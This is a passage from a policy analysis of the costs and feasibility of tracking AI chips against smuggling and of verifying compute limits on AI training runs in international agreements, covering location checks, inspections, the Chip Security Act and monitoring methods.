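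A full physical inventory is more thorough. Auditors visit a data centre, read the identity of each chip and compare the list with the owner's records. This is good evidence that the chips were there on that day, though the owner could move them afterwards. The cost per chip depends on how many sit in one place. By the rough estimate made earlier, one more chemical inspection costs the OPCW about €31,000. If a data-centre visit cost the same, it would work out at about €3 a chip for a site with 10,000 chips and €310 for a site with 100. Video walkthroughs cost less, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the pictures. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group.)

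The newest idea is to verify roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which identifies it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in China. A chip can delay its reply to seem further away, but it cannot reply faster than light allows. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be, while a slow one might be due to smuggling or just a busy network.

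IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software system for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A comparison by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found location checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. According to CSET's *export controls* page, the best arrangement would probably combine the two, with only a few inspections.

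Inspections could partly make up for the method's weaknesses. Somebody with physical access to a chip might extract its key and load it into another device, which could then respond from Malaysia while the chip was in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead of stored keys. They identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

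Chips also send no signal while they are in a crate or a warehouse, when much of the smuggling happens. A distributor in a third country imports them legally, relabels them and ships them on. The tracking system would show only that the chips had never checked in, and by then they might already be in China. The system's main practical use is to identify which customer to stop supplying. Being cut off hurts a distributor that hopes for years of orders more than it hurts a shell company set up for one shipment.

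### Estimates of smuggling

Smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, according to the most widely quoted estimate. At $30,000 each, they would have been worth $4.2 billion. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, reports that this would be 6% of China's capacity for running AI models and 10% of its capacity for training them, or 30% and 40% on higher estimates. Epoch AI estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that smuggled chips provide around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it.

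Nvidia gives a much lower figure, saying that the diversion found in recent court cases was less than half of 1%, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. That figure and the estimate of 140,000 chips almost certainly measure different things. If 140,000 chips were half of 1% of a year's sales, total sales would be 28 million, more than all the frontier AI chips in Epoch's count. Nvidia's figure covers only the smuggling that prosecutors have caught, so it is better read as a minimum.

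The smuggling cases in court have grown larger. In late 2025 American prosecutors were pursuing smuggling rings in cases involving more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. By October 2026 a broker had pleaded guilty in New York in a case involving $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers, and Taiwan had indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300, one of its newest models. Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but in December 2026 he told the Senate that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly helped them.

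Some new evidence about chip supply comes from the AI models made with the chips. Before training starts, a computer fills a model with random-looking numbers, and the pattern depends slightly on the type of chip. In November 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets*, the American researcher Will Depue reported finding traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. His method also correctly identified the hardware used for 24 models whose makers had disclosed it. But it doesn't show where the chips were. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which American law largely did not restrict, so a Blackwell trace shows that a company had access to the chips but doesn't show that anyone smuggled them.

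### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of the House followed within a week. The bill would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have a way to verify where the chips are, and to tell the government if they suspect diversion. It allows more than one method of verification. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits or inventories, certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips, and location checks through landmark servers.

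The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, but the White House had not endorsed it (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). It was still not law when Huang testified on 3 December. The head of an AI safety advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending measures would pass (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)).

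The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the government's share of the cost at $12 million between 2026 and 2031, which would pay the equivalent of ten full-time employees an average of $240,000 a year each. The same amount would buy 400 chips. If smuggling continued at the rate estimated for 2024, the bill would have to prevent less than one diversion in a thousand for the value of those chips to match the government's spending.

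The estimate includes much less detail on costs to industry. The office expects the bill's mandates on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for an expensive mandate. But that figure covers only requests for information from companies that do not need a licence. The office does not count new licence conditions as mandates, because companies have no right to a licence. Tracking would be such a condition, so the figure leaves out the main cost to chipmakers. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would order the government to study the cost of the tracking methods, so Congress may be asked to approve the requirement before there is an official estimate of its cost.

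### The cost of one prevented diversion

An invented example shows which numbers such a study would need. Suppose tracking costs $300 per chip, smugglers would otherwise divert 2% of chips, and tracking stops half of those diversions. Out of every 100 chips, two would have gone astray and tracking saves one. It costs $300 × 100, or $30,000, to save it, about the price of the chip. In general,

cost per prevented diversion = cost per chip ÷ (share diverted × share of diversions stopped)

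The result is sensitive to each input.

| Case | Cost per chip | Share diverted | Share stopped | Cost per prevented diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $300 | 2% | 50% | $30,000 |
| Cheaper tracking | $30 | 2% | 50% | $3,000 |
| More expensive tracking | $1,000 | 2% | 50% | $100,000 |
| Less smuggling | $300 | 0.5% | 50% | $120,000 |
| More smuggling | $300 | 5% | 50% | $12,000 |
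| Easily fooled tracking | $300 | 2% | 10% | $150,000 |
| Very reliable tracking | $300 | 2% | 90% | $16,700 |

The cost per chip probably has the widest range. If the software costs $1 million and the government spends its $12 million, tracking a million chips costs $13 per chip, or $1,300 per prevented diversion. The example's $300 per chip allows another $287 million for inspections, company staff and disruption. A system that relied mostly on software probably wouldn't need that much, but one that sent auditors to many small sites might.

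Tracking only high-risk customers would also lower the cost of preventing each diversion. If a quarter of the customers bought a quarter of the chips and accounted for all the smuggling, 8% of their chips would be diverted. Tracking only those customers would cost $7,500 per prevented diversion, a quarter as much as tracking everyone. Smugglers would then try to buy through untracked customers, so some checks on those customers would still be necessary.

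The $30,000 is about the price of the chip, but that price doesn't measure what the United States loses when a smuggler diverts one. The manufacturer has already received its money, and the chip goes on working. The United States loses some security, and how much depends on what the chip does for China. A hundred extra chips may make no difference to a country that has a million, but ten thousand might let a military laboratory train a system that it otherwise could not.

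The marginal test therefore needs an estimate of the harm. Suppose 10,000 diverted chips would do $1 billion of damage to American security, or $100,000 each. Tracking that costs $30,000 per prevented diversion would pass the test if the buyer could not replace the chips. But the buyer will look for substitutes, perhaps by renting chips abroad or buying Chinese ones. If these replace more than 70% of the lost capacity, tracking prevents less than $30,000 of harm per chip and fails the test. The chip's price matters only as evidence of how much the buyer wants it.

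The effect on China's total capacity is a more useful guide than the number of chips. If smuggled chips provide 10% of its training capacity, stopping half of them would eventually reduce that capacity by 5%. If they provide a third of its computing power, the reduction would be about 17%. Both reductions would be smaller if China replaced some of the lost chips with substitutes.

### What chipmakers object to

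Chipmakers say they lost the Chinese market because of American controls. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres is close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The controls are only part of the reason, because Beijing also discourages its companies from buying American chips, with exceptions for a few large firms. Tracking would not forbid any sale that the law now allows, and it could preserve some sales. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Restrictions on whole countries also affect honest buyers, and a reliable way to check where chips are would weaken the case for such restrictions. Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes wider controls only for chips that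 lack such security features.

Whether tracking is technically possible is disputed, at least in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). Nvidia has not confirmed his account, and he says the company put nothing in writing. At the end of November 2026, however, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own location-tracking technology, which supports his account. The announcement also suggests that the added cost is bearable, since Nvidia accepted it without a law requiring it.

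A more serious worry is that tracking would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, which almost no manufacturer adopted. The comparison is loose, because Clipper was meant to expose private communications, while a location check needs only a signed reply and its timing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that nothing in the bill may be read as requiring a "kill switch" that disables a chip.

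But monitoring software can have flaws. In October 2026 the security firm Lava disclosed a flaw in a tool that data centres use to monitor Nvidia chips, which let an outsider crash the monitoring. Many operators had also left the tool open to the internet, where anyone could see which chips they had. Nvidia has corrected the flaw, and neither problem came from location tracking, but a tracking requirement would put more monitoring software on valuable machines. The objection will be stronger against a bill that Foster plans for 2027, which would require a chip to confirm a licence before it could operate, because an error in that system could stop a data centre.

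False alarms add to the cost of tracking. Suppose an exporter sells a million chips, smugglers divert 2% of them, and tracking flags half of the diverted chips, or 10,000. If 1% of the chips that were not diverted also fail to respond because they are broken, in storage or badly connected, they add 9,800 false alarms, about half the total. If smugglers divert only 0.5%, four alarms in five are false. An alarm should therefore lead to a phone call or a visit before any penalty. Visits are affordable when thousands of unresponsive chips are supposed to be in one building, but much less so when the chips are scattered.

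Critics add that smugglers will learn to deceive the system, and some surely will. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that faking the locations of the many thousands of chips in a large data centre is much harder than faking the locations of a few. That is a good answer if the harm comes mainly from large clusters, but it would be a poor one if a few hundred chips were enough to do serious damage.

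Finally, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China despite objections from* (2025) reports that Nvidia and AMD both argue that tighter controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Investors seem to see prospects in that industry, since shares in the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads rose about 500% when it went public in December 2025. But this objection, too, is mostly to the ban rather than to tracking. China would want its own chips as long as Washington could cut off the supply, and tracking adds only a little to that motive. Tracking could matter more in other countries, where buyers might prefer a Chinese chip to one that an American company can track. For now the Chinese chips are weaker, so the risk is mainly a future one.

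### Tracking a rival that has agreed to it

The United States imposes these controls alone. China has promised nothing and gains nothing when they work, so its companies have a strong reason to evade them. Under an agreement, by contrast, each country would declare its chips, let the other check them, and get something in return.

Export controls apply to American chips sent abroad, but an agreement would also have to cover those at home, because most of the world's AI chips are outside China. Epoch attributes only about 1.12 million of the 20.2 million to China. Chinese officials would want proof of what American companies own, and the United States would have to accept inspectors, or at least signals that China trusted, in its own data centres. Much of the burden that now falls on foreign customers would then fall on American firms, along with the security risk of transparency that Coe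 and Vaynman describe. For example, a list of large data centres would also show an adversary what to target.

Location checks might keep that cost down, because they can confirm a chip's region without revealing its address. But each country would have to trust the device. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies building in any such access. A government this suspicious of ordinary commercial chips is very unlikely to accept a tracking system designed by its rival. Joint development, which Vaynman suggested for other monitoring tools, seems necessary here, and both sides would need to run the landmark servers.

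An agreement would also change the value of preventing a diversion. Under export controls, each diverted chip adds a little to a rival's capacity. Under an agreement, a few thousand missing chips could be harmless or could be the start of a secret project, depending on how many chips a significant violation requires. Tracking would be worth paying for if it kept the number of missing chips below that level, even at a high cost per chip.

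### Old chips and Chinese chips

A tracking system that begins today would miss the chips already sold. Epoch counts 20.2 million chips and identifies no company as the owner of nearly 4.5 million of them. Of these, 1.12 million are attributed to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Software updates could add some older chips to the system, and Nvidia has looked into this for its two previous generations, but an owner with something to hide would not install the updates.

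How much untracked chips matter depends on the agreement's purpose. If the aim is to slow a rival in a race, they matter less as new, tracked chips arrive. If the world had 20 million untracked chips and added 20 million tracked ones each year, only a quarter would be untracked after three years, and those would be the oldest and weakest. But if the aim is to keep anyone from secretly assembling a dangerous cluster, the number of untracked chips matters more than their share. Hiding 1% of today's stock would leave about 200,000 chips, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000. An agreement would therefore need an inventory of old chips when it began. Such an inventory could be hard to verify, since chemical inspectors in Syria found it much easier to check what the government had declared than to find what it had left out.

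Chinese production weakens the case for tracking American exports. Keeping an Nvidia chip out of China does little good if a Chinese company buys a Huawei chip instead. Nvidia says the smuggled chips are negligible compared with China's domestic computing power. If so, tracking is worth very little, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the estimate that smuggled chips provide a third of that power. Chinese factories also still depend on foreign equipment. CSET finds that Chinese toolmakers are steadily improving but that lithography, the printing of circuits, remains one of their weakest areas. Some supposedly domestic chips have also come from abroad. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper by the Washington research institute CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Controls on finished Nvidia chips would have missed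 them, but better checks on who was ordering from TSMC might have caught them.

Under a mutual agreement, Chinese production would be less of a problem, because inspectors could count chips at Chinese factories as they would at TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for the most advanced chips is infeasible at present because such plants are too large and complex. But Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate is ending, while some of the tracking hardware an agreement might need would take years to develop and several more to spread. American export controls may shorten that period by giving China a reason to build more factories of its own, which could make chips harder to count later.

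## Monitoring large AI training runs

A complete register of AI chips would not show what the chips are computing. A data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. An agreement that limits AI development therefore needs a way to check the computation itself.

Most proposals define the limit by the size of a training run, the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. Engineers measure it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as additions, and the number of FLOP above which a rule applies is called a compute threshold. One of the strictest proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of AI far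 more capable than people. The proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power outside a monitored site than that of 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on the same scale. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the proposal would allow for a new model.

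### What inspectors would need to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, splits verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a company's chips did the work it reports, that this work follows the rules, that the company's known data centres did no other large jobs, and that no hidden data centres exist. The last task depends mainly on locating and counting chips. For the others, inspectors have to learn something about the computation, and a chip doing banned work looks the same as one doing permitted work.

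A government that plans to cheat will choose whichever of the four tasks gives inspectors the least chance of catching it. The overall chance of detecting a violation is therefore only about as high as the chance for that task.

The RAND paper proposes six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. The layers are security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Ordinary inspections would support them.

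### How the checks would work

Inspectors visiting a data centre can count chips, trace cables, install seals and cameras, and look for rooms missing from the plans, but they can't see what a chip is calculating. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers build tamper-resistant monitoring into the hardware.

Nobody has published an estimate of what that access would cost. The nearest precedent in arms control is the portal monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna. It cost the United States $12.4 million a year for the two factories, or about $15 million a year per factory at today's prices. At that rate, resident inspectors at 100 data centres would cost $1.5 billion a year. The comparison is loose because the inspectors at Votkinsk only had to check whether a vehicle held a missile.

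Power monitoring starts from the fact that a working chip uses electricity. Meters show how many hours the chips were active, and inspectors then ask whether the reported work explains those hours:

Hours explained = reported operations ÷ (operations per hour at full speed × share of full speed achieved)

The last term is hard to estimate because, according to Baker and colleagues, chips run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of full speed, depending on the job and how well engineers have written the software. Suppose a company reports a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that can each do 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at full speed. If the chips ran at 40% of full speed, the job took about 69 million chip-hours. An inspector who assumes 50% will expect only 56 million and wrongly conclude that the company hid a fifth of its work. An inspector who assumes too low a speed can miss real violations.

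Recording network traffic gives better evidence, but the fastest links between chips carry about a terabyte a second, enough to fill an ordinary hard drive almost immediately. Engineers would also have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the machine to fit a recorder on these links. Links between servers are slower and easier to tap, but they reveal less.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) suggest recording only what enters and leaves the building. Their device would turn each batch of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that nobody can convert back into the original. The company would keep the data, and inspectors would receive only the fingerprints. Inspectors would later pick a fingerprint at random, and the company would have to produce matching data inside a sealed facility, which it could not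 do if it had altered its records.

For a site with 100,000 chips, the paper estimates that hard drives for a year's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the site's cost. Storing the fingerprints would add about €3.6 million at the same price per drive. These figures overstate the cost of storage because they assume a very wasteful data format, but they understate the cost of the whole system because they leave out the recording devices, the sealed facility, the guards and the staff. They are also for a site that serves customers, and recording the traffic of a large training run would require more equipment.

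A larger gap is that the method doesn't directly show that no secret work took place, though it makes it hard to get the results out of the building. A company might also hide data inside the answers its models give to customers. In the worst case the paper considers, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a large model this way in under three days. The proposed remedy is to make AI software produce exactly the same output every time it is given the same input, so that inspectors can spot any alteration.

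Inspectors could test a company's account of a training run by repeating samples of it. During training, a company saves snapshots of the unfinished model. Inspectors would choose two neighbouring snapshots at random, repeat the training between them with the reported code and data, and check whether they get the same result. Repeating 1% of a run takes roughly 1% of the computing. Random checks suit large sites because the number needed doesn't grow with the number of records. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. If only one in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to 27%.

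These percentages hold only if a check always detects a false record. Researchers have proposed several defences against forged training histories, but Baker and colleagues note that experimental testing has been limited. The same program can also produce slightly different results on different chips, even when nobody is cheating.

Repeating the training requires the model, the data and the code, which are what a company most wants to hide. Researchers have therefore proposed a data centre that both sides trust. The inspecting side would supply the computers and secure them against tampering. The inspected side would guard the building, supervise the operators and control everything that leaves, ideally limiting it to a "pass" or "fail". *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, combines such a centre with simple monitoring devices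 in ordinary data centres. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted in 2026, would instead put a small audit room inside each monitored site. Each side and a third party would run separate computers there, and no result would leave the room until all three agreed.

Security features inside the chips could be the most exact method. Each chip would sign a record of every job it ran, and software that the owner could not alter would make sure every job was recorded. But the chips would have to withstand attack by the government that owns them, and such features have a poor security record. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and a competitor's protected-computing technologies. Designers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware.

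RAND's one large cost figure comes from this problem. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That chip count is out of date, and replacing the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count at the same price would cost about $600 billion. But companies replace their chips every few years anyway. If manufacturers put secure features into the next generation, the extra cost would come from the design work and any loss of speed, which nobody has estimated.

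The remaining layers rely on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project of that size would give inspectors many possible informants. Whistleblower programmes could offer rewards and regular private meetings with inspectors, and interviewers could compare several employees' accounts. A government could respond by using a small, closely watched team, and this will become easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

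| Method | Readiness | Money | Lost performance | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Available now | No published estimate | Occasional stops | Size, layout and equipment |
| Power monitoring | Meters exist, but reliable analysis does not | No published estimate; possibly millions of sensors | Little, unless rules restrict how software runs | Patterns of use |
| Recording traffic at the site boundary | Untested design | €22.5 million for a year's storage at a large site; no estimate for the full system | Delays of up to a tenth of a second | Little, if the design works |
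| Re-running samples | Small experiments | No published estimate | Extra record-keeping | Models, data and code |
| Trusted data centre | Nobody has built one | No published estimate | Little on the company's own chips | Everything sent there, if security fails |
| Features inside chips | Early versions, probably easy for a state to defeat | $120 billion to replace 4 million chips | Unknown | Chip designs |
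| Staff and intelligence | Available now | No published estimate, but relatively cheap | None | Whatever people reveal beyond the agreed questions |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The table supports their view that states cannot do this yet, but the five-year estimate is a forecast about devices that mostly have not been built.

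### Why a low threshold is expensive

A lower compute threshold makes monitoring more expensive in two ways. The more obvious is that the rule covers more people. The table shows how many H100 chips it would take to reach various thresholds in 100 days, assuming each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its full speed.

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Price of the chips |
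|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | $870 million |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | $87 million |
| 10^24 | 290 | $8.7 million |
| 10^23 | 29 | $870,000 |
| 10^22 | 3 | $90,000 |

Only a few of the richest companies could exceed the table's first threshold, while many universities could exceed the fourth. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for jobs that use thousands of chips for several months, roughly the top two rows. MIRI's proposal extends to the bottom of the table, so the RAND paper's feasibility judgments don't apply to it.

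The limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites makes sense because an unmonitored group of that size could not break the ban by itself within a useful time. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. However, they would need only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level above which runs require approval.

Small sites can make inspections much more expensive, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 95% of the 20.2 million chips are in sites with 10,000 chips each, and the other 5% are in sites with 100 each. There would be about 1,900 large sites and 10,100 small ones. If one visit cost €31,000, the rough price of an extra chemical inspection, visiting every large site once a year would cost €59 million. Visiting the small sites to cover the remaining 5% of the chips would cost another €313 million, about five times as much.

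A lower compute limit requires more precise measurement. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about a month to do 10^26 FLOP, or 8% of its yearly output. A fairly coarse meter might detect that much missing work. The same site would do 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, or 0.08% of its yearly output. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed of its chips varied by 1–2% with the time of day. A banned run of 10^24 FLOP would be much smaller than this normal variation, so power meters alone could not detect it in the yearly total.

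MIRI's researchers would avoid some of this difficulty with a simpler rule. If nobody may train large models, inspectors can check whether a site is training anything, instead of adding up how much training it has done. Even that is hard. Baker and colleagues consider general measurements such as power use too coarse to show what a site is doing, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also argues that inspectors need evidence about individual jobs. Still, a ban on nearly all large training would probably be cheaper to monitor than a rule that permitted most of it under conditions. But it would also forbid much more useful work, and the total test should include that loss.

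### When the same capability needs less computing

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed threshold will allow more dangerous models each year. To keep out the same models, the threshold has to drop tenfold in about 2.1 years if the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, or in about 1.3 years if it falls sixfold a year.

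Each tenfold drop moves the rule down one row in the table above. A government that began by watching owners of 2,900 chips would soon have to watch owners of 290, and then of 29. If most chips were in large data centres, the number of sites would grow less than tenfold each time, but it would keep growing. Faster chips add to the problem because fewer of them can do the same job. At some point the rule would cover equipment owned by small businesses and individuals, and visiting them all would be neither affordable nor tolerable.

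This also affects how to read the five-year estimate from Oxford. Over five years, a threefold annual fall reduces the computing needed by a factor of 243, and a sixfold fall reduces it by nearly 7,800. If a model takes 10^26 FLOP when work on verification begins, then by the time the system is ready it would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP at the slower rate and about 1.3 × 10^22 at the faster one. Engineers who design a system for today's largest runs may finish it when the runs they need to monitor are hundreds of times smaller.

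Scher and colleagues would slow the fall in the threshold by restricting research on AI algorithms as well as the size of training runs. If the restrictions cut the annual improvement in algorithms to a factor of 1.5, the threshold would need to drop tenfold only every 5.7 years. This would save a great deal on monitoring. But inspectors would then have to verify that scientists were not doing forbidden research, which they could do only through interviews, informants and intelligence. A new algorithm can fit in a notebook, and many people would object strongly to inspectors searching for one.

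Baker and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion. They think an agreement probably can't permanently prevent a particular capability from spreading, so monitoring should concentrate on the most advanced models and give everyone else time to prepare defences. On that view, the gain in the total test is the value of the years of delay, and a government should spend less on monitoring than it would for permanent safety.

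Companies can spread their training over many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that this weakens rules based on the size of a site and makes chip tracking, whistleblowers and financial checks more important. Harack and colleagues had already assumed this in 2025, when they designed their system for small data centres as well as large ones. Money spent on monitoring the largest data centres therefore buys less assurance than it seems to, though it still helps because spreading a project out requires more purchases and more people who might talk. A government should judge a measure by how much it adds against a rival who has chosen the arrangement that inspectors watch least.

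### Which layers are worth adding

A cheat looks for the weakest point, so the value of a new layer of verification depends on where it is added. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of false reports, 70% of unreported jobs at known data centres and 40% of hidden data centres. A cheat would build a hidden data centre and face a 40% chance of detection. Raising the detection rate at known data centres from 70% to 95% would not change that chance, but raising the rate for hidden ones from 40% to 65% would increase it by 25 percentage points. If the yearly chance of an attempt was 10% and a successful violation would do $100 billion of harm, the improvement for hidden data centres would be worth up to $2.5 billion a year.

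By this reasoning, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence should come first. They apply to all four tasks, including the search for hidden sites, and governments could start them without new technology. They also help protect the technical layers, because anyone who tampered with a monitoring device would need accomplices, who might report it. But nobody knows how often these methods would succeed against a determined state. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff, yet its scale stayed hidden for years until one scientist defected.

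Inspections and one power meter per rack of servers are a sensible second purchase if the compute threshold is high, because they would make it difficult to use a large part of a known data centre for a secret project. They would add much less if the threshold were as low as 10^24 FLOP.

Inspectors need both recorded traffic and re-run samples. Fingerprints prove only that a company has not changed its records since it made the fingerprints, so inspectors must re-run samples to test whether the records were true from the start. The recorded traffic lets inspectors, rather than the company, choose which samples to test. If the designs work, this pair probably adds the most assurance at known sites for its price, but that is a guess because there is no cost estimate for the sealed facility.

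A power meter on every chip and a recorder on every link between chips would largely duplicate each other. Such redundancy is most valuable when the layers are weak or untested, as these are. If each layer catches 40% of violations, two catch 64% and a third adds 14 percentage points, whereas if each catches 80%, two catch 96% and a third adds only about three points. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but several rely on the same guards and cameras to keep the building sealed, so a bribed guard could defeat two or three at once.

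Replacing existing chips comes last. It would cost $120 billion, or $24 billion a year over five years. Even if a violation would do $1 trillion of harm, to justify that cost, the new chips would have to lower the yearly chance of one by 2.4 percentage points beyond the reduction from the cheaper layers. Requiring secure features in chips that companies were going to buy anyway, however, could easily be worth the cost.

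### One per cent of AI investment

Monitoring looks affordable compared with what companies spend on AI. Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. A 1% charge on that investment would raise about $7 billion a year. The IAEA spends €171.4 million on nuclear verification and the OPCW's entire budget is €82.9 million, a total of roughly $300 million, so the charge would cover both about 24 times over. The same money could instead pay for resident inspectors at more than 450 data centres, at the price of the portals at Votkinsk and Magna.

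The $725 billion includes spending on things other than AI equipment, such as Amazon's warehouses, and excludes Chinese companies, which would also need inspectors. Halving the figure would still leave about 12 times the two budgets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that companies and governments would accept a system that cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitored, and preferably less than 1%. That is a guess about politics, but it implies that a 1% charge is not extravagant.

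Lost performance could easily cost more than the monitoring equipment. If monitoring slowed every chip by 5%, companies would in effect lose 5% of their investment, or $36 billion of the year's planned spending. False alarms would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues list several responses to an unexplained result, including shutting down the suspect computers while inspectors investigate. If a chip earns $2 an hour, shutting down a site with 100,000 chips for a day costs $4.8 million. Engineers should therefore worry less about the price of a recorder than about whether it slows the chips or raises too many false alarms.

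### Whether secrecy costs more than money

The industry could probably already pay for most of these systems, so the main obstacle may be secrecy rather than money. An inspector can study a missile without taking it home, but a model is a file, and a rival who copies it gets the product of billions of dollars of work and can start using it the same day. If losing a leading company's models and methods would do $100 billion of harm, a monitoring system that raised the yearly chance of a leak by seven percentage points would add $7 billion a year in expected losses, as much as the whole 1% charge.

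Governments also have secrets in AI data centers. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. They call the conflict between openness and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. Spending more on verification doesn't remove that conflict, and in Coe and Vaynman's model, better inspections can make a deal less likely.

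The monitoring equipment is itself a threat, because a recorder that one government installs in another's data centre could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Proving that a complex chip has none is extremely difficult. According to the draft paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices. The draft concludes that the system can tolerate practically no leaks to the inspecting side. Such a leak could give away the model, while a small leak to the inspected side might let a company hide a little work.

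Inspectors need an answer but don't have to see the evidence behind it. Nuclear researchers built a system called CIVET that measured the radiation from a warhead and showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed. Designs for monitoring AI training follow the same principle. In Cankaya and colleagues' scheme, neither government has to trust the other's processors. A simple glass splitter copies the light in each cable, so the company can see every signal that goes to the inspectors and confirm that it contains only fingerprints. Both sides have to examine the splitter, which is much easier than examining a chip.

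The UK's AI Security Institute has used protected-computing features in existing chips to trial confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. But a method that works between two cooperating organizations might not withstand an attack by a hostile government.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical method, might one day make the sealed facility unnecessary. They let a company prove that it ran a particular computation without revealing the model. At present they are far too slow for checking everything a data centre does. In one demonstration, proving a single pass of about 2,000 words or word fragments through a medium-sized model took over 13 minutes. That speed might still be acceptable if inspectors needed only a few thousand random checks.

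Privacy-preserving designs suit known data centres particularly well, because the secrets are inside data that a company has already agreed to submit. They would help little in the search for hidden sites, where a government may refuse to let inspectors into a military base because of what else they might see there. They are also weakest after a failed check, which could mean cheating, a software error or a broken part. Inspectors may need to see more than a "fail" to find out which. Unless the parties agree beforehand how much each step of an investigation may reveal, every false alarm will put more secrets at risk.

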